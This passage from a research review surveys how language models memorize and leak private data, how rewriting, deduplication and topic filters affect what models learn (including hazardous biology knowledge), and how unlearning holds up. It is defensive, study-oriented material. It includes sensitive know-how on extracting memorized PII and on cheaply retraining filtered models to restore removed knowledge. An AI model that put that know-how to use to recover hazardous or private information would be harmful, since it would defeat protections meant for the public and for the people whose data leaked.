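A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of one half on average (a geometric mean), so low perplexity indicates a leak. They measured capability by the perplexity of complete records that the model had not trained on, and of the last drug in such records. Lower perplexity is better on both of these measures.

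Perplexities are hard to compare across methods, so they also ranked each secret against 6,300 other invented drug names by the probability the model gave each name after the original record. The *exposure* of a secret is log₂(6,301 / rank). A secret ranked first has an exposure of 12.6 bits, one ranked hundredth has 6.0 bits, and random ranking would give an average of about 1.4 bits.

| Training | Qwen: exposure | Qwen: secrets ranked first | gpt-oss: exposure | gpt-oss: secrets ranked first |
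|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Identifiers removed | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Differentially private training | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| The same, privacy-aware | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Rewritten by Qwen | 7.85 | 30% | 4.91 | 7% |
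| The same, privacy-aware | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |

Removing identifiers did almost nothing to hide the drugs, because drug names are not identifiers and the software left them in place. Unlike a model trained on the original records, a model trained on the edited ones could not learn which named patient took a drug, provided the software caught every name. It could still reveal the drug to someone who already had the rest of the patient's medical history.

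Ordinary rewriting appears to protect privacy fairly well, even when the instructions say to preserve every medical fact. After training on the original records, the Qwen model had a 16% chance of producing a secret that appeared in one record and a 99% chance of producing one that appeared in 64. After ordinary rewriting by GPT-5.5, the chance was at most about 0.1%, regardless of the number of copies. This seems at first to contradict the concern about rewriting, since the model was less likely to produce a secret after training on up to 64 restatements of it than after training on a single original.

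But this test prompts models with the original wording, which the models trained on rewritten records had never processed. Shilov and colleagues' test of paraphrased canaries had the same limitation. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, GPT-5.5's ordinary rewrite still contains the patient's full name, address, Social Security number and secret drug. A model could have learned all of these and still show little leakage on the verbatim test.

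The semantic test is a fairer way to test the concern because its question resembles neither version of the record. But it has a problem when the rewriter alters names. In the same example, Qwen's rewrite shortens "Lenora325 Daugherty83" to "Lenora Daugherty", so a question that uses the original name no longer matches the training text exactly.

Zhao and colleagues also compared training once on each of five independent rewrites with training five times on one rewrite. Leakage and capability were similar in the two conditions, and the single rewrite did slightly better overall. This is their study's closest comparison of variety with repetition, and it showed no sign that variety made secrets leak more. But it is a weak test. The rewriter processed each copy of a canary separately, so canaries with several copies had varied texts in both conditions. Only the twenty canaries with a single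 copy provided a clean comparison of one text with five.

### Rewriting that leaves details out

Rewriting can also remove private facts from a corpus, and privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 usually did. A model trained on the rewritten text was no more likely to produce the typical secret than if it had never trained on the records. Differentially private training protected the secrets slightly better but reduced the model's capability much more.

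The failures came from individual secrets. Of the twenty that appeared 16 times, for example, the Qwen model produced one about 0.5% of the time, while the next most likely had a chance of about one in 100 billion. Rewriting each copy separately gives a secret many chances to remain in the text. If a rewriter overlooks a private detail in 2% of its attempts, at least one of 64 rewrites will contain the detail about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). A system that rewrites each document many times must therefore be much more reliable than one that rewrites it once.

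The secrets in this experiment were also easy to spot, because an invented drug that appears in no other patient's record is exactly the kind of detail the instructions describe. Many private facts, such as a miscarriage or a criminal record, are common. In the printed example, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrite kept the miscarriage, changed the criminal record to "legal involvement", and gave the patient a new name, address and date of birth. These changes break the link to the original patient only if the combination of remaining details does not identify her.

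Privacy-aware rewriting also led to higher capability scores than ordinary rewriting in most comparisons. This is surprising for a method that deliberately changes facts, but layout may explain it. In the printed example, the privacy-aware rewrites keep the layout of the original record, while the ordinary ones turn it into prose or bulleted lists. Both capability measures use unseen records in the original layout, so training on that layout helps a model score well, and neither measure tests whether the model has learned any medicine.

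The example also shows a problem that these measures would not detect. GPT-5.5 replaced a history of heart bypass surgery with a different heart procedure, and Qwen added an ectopic pregnancy that the original record does not mention. Such changes are acceptable in one fictional patient's record, but a system given the same instruction to replace every unusual detail across a whole corpus would fill its versions of encyclopedia articles and scientific papers with false statements. Many of the facts that developers want to teach by synthetic augmentation are also rare and distinctive, so the system would have to distinguish them from private facts. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

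Inspecting the rewrites can show how well they protect privacy, but not how capable a model trained on them will be. Zhao and colleagues had another language model compare each rewrite with its original. That model's privacy ratings closely tracked leakage on the verbatim test, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Its quality ratings had a correlation of −0.64 with measured capability, so the rewrites it rated higher tended to produce less capable models.

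### Recitation is a poor guide to what a model reveals

Zhao and colleagues used a semantic test partly because of *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026). Sander and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies that included personal information, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the information in several ways. Models that were better at reciting the biographies did not necessarily reveal more in conversation. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, in which models could recite biographies they had seen in only one wording and still fail to answer questions about them. Sander and colleagues also found that information was easier to extract from models that were better at manipulating what they knew, even if those models were smaller, and that some attributes were easier to extract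 than others.

Zhao and colleagues' own results also support this. Across their methods, the verbatim and semantic measures had a correlation of about 0.85, but among the methods with the most verbatim leakage (a perplexity below 100), it was only 0.39 for the Qwen model and 0.05 for gpt-oss. Correlations usually fall over a narrower range, so these low figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a developer comparing several leaky methods could not rely on the verbatim test to find the one that reveals the most in answer to questions.

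Recall of personal data memorized from ordinary training text also seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts cut the number of email addresses and Twitter handles recovered to between about a quarter and a third of the original number. This dependence on wording gives the people whose data was memorized some accidental protection. Rewriting the training text could weaken that protection by putting private facts into wordings that people are more likely to use.

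### Training on one fact can expose another

A private fact can also become easier to extract without any additional text about it. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this with email addresses from Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public during a US government investigation. They inserted each address once into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on it. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and counted the training addresses in its output.

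The model did not produce some addresses soon after training on them but did produce them later, after training on other text. To find out why, Borkar and colleagues took 177 such cases, removed the later passages that contained names from the addresses, and repeated that stretch of training. The model then produced only ten of the 177 addresses. Text about one person had evidently helped the model produce the address of another person with a similar name.

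In a second experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on increasingly large sets of email addresses. The addresses in the smallest set leaked up to about 7.5 times as often when the model had also trained on all the others. Part of this increase may occur because a model trained on more email addresses probably writes more of them in general, so it has more chances to produce any particular one. The risk to the people whose addresses leak is the same either way. A rewriting system that repeats names across many texts might have a similar effect on others who share those names, though they did not test rewriting.

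Even harmless training on an unrelated subject can increase leakage. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three finished models on 1,052 questions about obscure facts, none involving email addresses or similar personal identifiers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-reward answers more probable. Here, an answer earned the full reward if it contained the correct fact.

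They then tested the models on the addresses of 200 Enron employees, and separately counted how many real Enron addresses the models listed when the prompt included no name.

| Model | Addresses recalled from names, before | After | Addresses listed without names, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 50 | 83 |

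Guessing is unlikely to explain the increase. Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded addresses that follow common patterns, such as a first and last name separated by a dot, and recall of invented addresses stayed at zero. DeepSeek also refused requests exactly as often after training as before, so fewer refusals can't explain its result. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhang and Mireshghallah report results for the version of each model that recalled the most addresses during training. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning on another task, such as mathematics, so it doesn't show that practice with facts in particular caused the increase.

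The result resembles the celebrity effect in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where varied text about some people made facts about others extractable. But varied biographies changed how the model stored facts during pretraining. The email addresses were already in the models before reinforcement learning began, so the new training can only have made them easier to retrieve. This is closer to Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which a little practice with questions made rote-memorized facts usable. The effect also spread from trivia questions to email addresses, while in the earlier experiments it stayed within one kind of fact.

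A developer therefore can't assume that a private fact is safe because the finished model fails to produce it. Anyone who can train the model further may be able to get it to produce the fact, even without knowing the fact or having any text about it. Question-and-answer texts in a synthetic corpus might have a similar effect, since they also give a model practice in retrieving facts, but nobody appears to have tested this with private data.

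### Hazardous facts

There also appears to be no direct test of how rewriting affects the learning of hazardous knowledge. Zhao and colleagues mention knowledge relevant to biological misuse as another kind of sensitive information, but they experimented only with medical records. The conclusion that rewriting would help models learn hazardous facts therefore rests on analogy with harmless ones.

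The analogy is reasonable, because next-token training adjusts the weights in the same way whether a fact is useful or dangerous. Models learned technical material, such as scientific papers, better from Lee and colleagues' reformulations than from copies. Text generated by methods such as EntiGraph could also state a dangerous conclusion that the original leaves for an expert reader to draw.

Rewriting might also affect hazardous facts differently. A language model trained to decline harmful requests may refuse to rewrite a dangerous passage or leave out its most important details. Rewriting can also introduce errors or lose exact details, and a technical task may fail because of one wrong detail.

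The closest experiment is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied models pretrained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The researchers fine-tuned some of these models on synthetic documents containing deliberately false information about the subject, hoping to suppress dangerous knowledge further. Instead, the documents often raised the models' scores on tests of related knowledge.

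Documents with false central claims may still have taught the models correct vocabulary and background. Or the models may have become better at the test without learning much about the subject, as happened with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' fictional events. The experiment did not compare rewriting with repetition, so it can't show which would teach hazardous facts better. It shows that synthetic text about a dangerous subject can raise measured knowledge even when the text was written to lower it.

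Researchers could test the analogy without any dangerous material by inventing a technical procedure that works only in a fictional world. They could train models on copies, paraphrases and reformulations of it, then check whether the models recall every step and combine the steps correctly. Until someone does this, developers have good reason to remove sensitive documents before rewriting a corpus, because rewriting may produce many versions of any document they miss.

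## Filtering and deduplication as limits on what models know

The number of sensitive documents a developer misses depends largely on whether the removal method checks wording or topic. Deduplication and the usual methods for removing test questions look for wording that matches another text. A topic filter estimates what a document is about, so it is much more likely to catch a restatement, which has the same subject as the original but may share few of its words.

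### Matching wording

Exact deduplication removes identical texts, and fuzzy deduplication also removes near-copies. As Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *FOLD*, fuzzy methods split each document into overlapping sequences of typically three to five words, called n-grams. They then compare the sets of n-grams from two documents, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (n-grams in both A and B) / (n-grams in A, B or both)

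If the Jaccard similarity between two documents' sets of n-grams exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7, the system keeps only one of the documents. Comparing every pair of documents on the web would take far too long, so standard systems first reduce each document to a short signature. A hash function assigns each n-gram an effectively random number, and the signature records the lowest number under each of about a hundred such functions. For each function, the probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the fraction of matching numbers in their signatures estimates it well.

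Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word page alters three of its 198 three-word sequences. The two versions share 195 of 201 sequences, a similarity of 0.97, so the system removes one of them. But "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and "Below −10 °C, the metal zorvathine turns liquid" share only one of 14 sequences, "below −10 °C", a similarity of 0.07. Bore and colleagues point out that finding texts with the same meaning is a different problem.

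Developers use similar matching to remove benchmark questions from training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report on six open models, describes a scan for eight-token sequences that also occur in a benchmark item. The software extends each match token by token and gives more weight to rare sequences. The team removed 88,625 documents this way, and about 87% of the matches were near-exact copies. The team acknowledges that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

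This gap matters more for their corpus than for most, because about 10 trillion tokens of it are synthetic. For 1.1 billion of the documents, a language model received a question and several retrieved web pages and wrote a new text, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum. If one of those pages contained a benchmark question, a model trained on the new text could learn the answer from wording that the scan would not match.

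### How many restated questions remain

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such texts in 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. This definition is broader than restatement because it includes more general problems with the same solution.

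For each test question, the researchers used numerical representations of meaning to find the closest training texts, then had a language model check up to 100 of these from each of five datasets for semantic duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, had at least one, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. For instance, one MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included a differently written function that does the same thing.

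Standard removal methods caught few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates probably understate what the methods achieve on raw data, because Olmo's developers had already removed many matching texts, leaving the duplicates that were harder to catch.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 46.4% on MBPP and 66.0% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories.

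| Training text | Questions with duplicates in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |

On MBPP, as in many earlier experiments, exact copies helped most with the copied questions, while reworded versions helped more with the others. But each half of the benchmark had only about 210 questions, so these differences could be due to chance. On MuSR, scores rose just as much on questions with no duplicates in training, so the model must have learned how to solve this kind of problem and not just particular answers. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates did not help, and one type lowered scores by almost 9 points.

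In a more realistic test, each duplicated MuSR question had four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples, a rate based on findings for MBPP. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other questions than the same models trained without duplicates. However, 125 questions had duplicates, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for a single benchmark.

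These experiments concern skills more than facts. They show that text that passes standard removal methods can substantially change a model's abilities, but they can't show how much a restated fact adds to its knowledge.

### What deduplication does to a fact

Suppose 1,000 web pages state the same fact: 900 copy one encyclopedia sentence, and the other 100 each word it differently. Perfect deduplication would leave 101 pages, one for each wording. It would remove most of the repetition that leads a model to recite the encyclopedia sentence, but keep the varied wording that made facts extractable in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

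Deduplication could therefore make a fact easier to extract if many copies would otherwise have led the model to overfit or rely on the words around the fact. This is most likely when the training set is small and the model makes many passes over it. In ordinary pretraining, with large batches and plenty of other text, copies and paraphrases taught facts about equally well, so the main effect of removing 900 copies would be that the model sees the fact 900 fewer times.

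Fewer exposures generally weaken learning. The pattern in the OLMo checkpoints discussed earlier suggests that going from 1,000 appearances to 101 would weaken it about as much as going from 100 to 10. Deduplication does the most harm to facts that appear only in copies of the same text. If 1,000 websites repeat the same sentence about an obscure company, deduplication leaves one exposure per pass, and the model may never learn the fact. It would leave all 1,000 exposures if each site had described the fact in its own words.

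The effect of deduplication also depends on how the developer uses the space it frees. Bore and colleagues found that 40% of the documents in one sample of web pages were near-copies. Replacing near-copies with new text reduces the model's exposure to the facts they contained, while making extra passes over the remaining pages exposes it more often to every surviving restatement. Altered copies that fall below the similarity threshold also remain, and a model can combine them through mosaic memory.

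Deduplication alone does not keep a subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers trained their unfiltered model on deduplicated web text, and it still answered about half of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, where guessing would give 25%. They did not train a model on the text before deduplication, so the experiment can't show whether deduplication reduced this knowledge.

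### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

The same researchers then built a two-stage filter to remove that subject. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of documents passed this blocklist and were not checked further. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents checked the flagged ones and kept those it classified as harmless, such as general biology texts.

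The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, mostly web text, with more selected material in a final phase. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final-phase documents. The weaker filter handled web text the same way but let the classifier restore flagged documents in the final phase, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents in that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

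The test, WMDP-Bio, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so the researchers made two more reliable versions. One dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model, though some models trained afterward to suppress the subject did worse still. The other version required the model to assess each answer separately, without seeing the rest, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

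The blocklist can catch many restatements because it matches terms rather than whole passages. A textbook chapter and a research paper on the same subject will probably share enough vocabulary for both to be flagged. But a forum post that explains the same idea in everyday language may contain only one listed term, or none. The classifier can't catch such a post either, because it runs only on documents that the blocklist has flagged.

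Too few such posts got through to raise scores on this test. That may be because the posts are rare on the web, or because the test questions use technical language and would not detect knowledge a model had learned in everyday terms.

The effect was also fairly durable. Training the filtered models on unrelated text did not improve their scores, and they resisted up to about 300 million tokens of further training on text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards withstood. This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for such training would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expect that obtaining the text would be harder.

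The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Filtering therefore offers much less protection if a model can search the web.

### Later studies of filtering

Document filters also miss facts that appear briefly in texts about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from mostly English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the most effective version, they substituted a placeholder for every token their classifier labeled medical and kept the rest of the document.

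The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The gap suggests that a large share of medical knowledge comes from passages that a document filter leaves in place. However, this measure favors token filtering, because a model that is never trained to predict medical words will be bad at predicting them, whatever else it knows. On two medical exams, both methods lowered scores to about chance. On open-ended medical questions, token filtering reduced correct answers considerably more than document filtering did.

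The difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Scaling up improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, training on the removed sequences restored the ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

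Filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that the filter misses. In their experiments, even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text made up for this, but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. Their classifier also detects text about medicine, so it may miss text that improves medical ability without appearing medical.

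Companies have published little about their own filters. *Deep Ignorance* reviewed public statements by leading developers in 2025 and found that several mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the result. Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite a 2025 Anthropic study that found filtering documents effectively reduced models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and explores whether developers could use the removed text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject.

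### What a missed document can become

Even a good filter can miss some mentions of a hazardous fact, and a rewriting system can then multiply them. Suppose a corpus mentions the fact 1,000 times and a filter catches 95% of the mentions, leaving 50. If the developer then has a language model write ten new versions of every remaining document, there will be 500 restatements of the fact, half the original number of mentions, and in more varied forms.

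Filtering after rewriting leaves the same number of texts, but they come from many more of the original mentions. Ten versions of each of 1,000 mentions make 10,000 texts, and a filter that misses 5% of them leaves 500. The chance that at least one of a mention's ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so about 400 of the original mentions would survive in some form. If the mentions contain different details, such as the steps of a procedure, the model could learn far more from these 500 texts than from 500 versions of the same 50 mentions.

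| Order of steps | Restatements left | Original mentions that survive in some form |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then rewrite | 500 | 50 |
| Rewrite, then filter | 500 | about 400 |
| Filter, rewrite, filter again | 25 | about 20 |

The last row assumes that the filter's second set of mistakes is unrelated to its first, which is unlikely because filters tend to miss the same kinds of text. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 mentions use standard technical terms, and the filter catches 99% of these. The other 100 use slang, old-fashioned names or another language, and the filter catches 59% of these. It catches 95% overall, but 41 of the 50 it misses are unusually worded. Running the same filter again on those 50 would catch none of them.

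Rewriting could make documents that the first filter missed easier or harder to catch. A generator that turns a slang-filled forum post into a textbook chapter will probably use the standard terms, and the second filter may then catch nearly all of the new versions. A generator that writes for children may instead remove the few technical words that could have triggered a match. The K2 Team's method of combining several web pages into one text also makes filtering harder, because a sensitive sentence can end up in a document that is mostly about something else. A classifier that checks individual passages or tokens would suit such text better than one that scores the whole document.

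Filtering the source text limits which facts reach the generator, and filtering the generator's output catches restatements that have become recognizable. A developer could estimate how many facts still get through by planting harmless invented ones in various wordings, including slang and translation, and counting how many survive each step.

### How rare a fact must be to stay unlearned

How many mentions a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model's size and on how much other text it trains on. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with web text in different proportions. The amount that models learned from the biographies dropped abruptly to almost nothing when the share of biographies fell below a certain level. For example, a model with 410 million weights recalled about 80% of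 the facts when biographies made up 40% of the training text, but almost none at 30%.

More training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person. Varied wording did not help either, even though the researchers shuffled the sentences and chose new templates at every exposure. Restatement can evidently make a learned fact easier to extract without making a model learn a fact that is too rare.

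Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training favors whichever use of a model's capacity reduces its overall prediction error the most. Storing one more bit about a fact that makes up a share f of the training text reduces the error by about f. Using the same capacity for general web text also reduces the error, but by less and less as the model grows. If the error on web text for a model of capacity M is

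L(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

then a little more capacity reduces it by αA · M^(−α−1) per bit. The model learns the fact only if f is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is proportional to

1 / M^(α+1)

For their web text, they estimated α at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. When they measured the threshold directly in models of different sizes, the exponent was 1.15. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. They also used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular subjects were, and found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families generally knew about less popular ones.

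These thresholds have a different cause from the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed, which arises because a model forgets a fact between exposures. They imply that a filter can be adequate for one model and inadequate for a larger one. Removing 95% of mentions makes a fact 20 times rarer, but by the measured exponent, a model about 13 times as large could learn it just as well from the mentions that remain. Rewriting each remaining mention ten times would lower the required model size by a factor of about seven. These figures are illustrative, since they assume that the total amount of training text stays the same and that a pattern found with small models and simple biographies applies to hazardous knowledge.

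Removing some facts can also help a model learn others. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. The researchers then randomly removed half of the people but kept the biographies' share of the training text constant. Because each remaining person appeared twice as often, accuracy rose to 37% over the whole original set, or roughly 75% on the people who remained. A filter that removes part of a subject could have the same effect if the developer fills the gap with more copies of the remaining texts on that subject.

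Short restatements can also push facts over the threshold. The researchers added compact entries with each person's name, birth date and occupation to a set of Wikipedia biographies, without increasing the set's share of the training text. When the entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A rewriting system that turns long documents into fact lists could likewise cause a model to learn a sensitive detail that the original text mentions only once in several pages.

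### Removing a fact after training

If a fact gets past the filters, a developer can try to remove it from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. In the most direct test, facts learned from varied restatements were easier to remove than facts learned from verbatim repetition, even though they are also easier to extract.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. In one data set, they tried to remove 100 of 862 facts and keep the rest. One method reverses training by adjusting the weights to make statements of the 100 facts less probable. The other trains a copy of the model heavily on those facts and subtracts the resulting changes from the original weights.

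Before unlearning, the models trained on paraphrases were better at completing the facts in new wordings. A Llama 2 model gave the right word an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after training on single descriptions. Yet for a given loss of other knowledge, the same unlearning methods removed facts learned from paraphrases more effectively, whether tested in the original wording or a new one. The researchers measured each model's losses relative to its initial scores to account for the different starting points.

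A possible explanation is that a model trained on paraphrases recalls a fact in much the same way from every wording, so weakening it in one wording weakens it in the others. This would fit the similar internal states that Zhang and colleagues found when their models could extract facts, but Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's main comparison doesn't test this explanation. Their models also learned the facts in fine-tuning, from only three paraphrases, and facts learned in pretraining from hundreds of different web pages may behave differently.

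They also found that facts were harder to remove when the models had learned them from longer passages that included facts to keep. Most facts on the web appear in such passages, and many reformulations combine several facts.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the wording of the text used for it. In one example in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), removing a fact in English had about half as much effect in languages with similar words and little effect in Russian or Portuguese, so a developer would need to repeat the process in other languages. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that seemed to have forgotten a set of facts recovered them with further training, and did so much more readily when the new text had the same sentence structure as the unlearned text.

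Filtering lasted longer than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's direct comparison. They applied a leading unlearning method to an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion weights, then trained it on medical text again until it regained its original performance. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that level, and one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.
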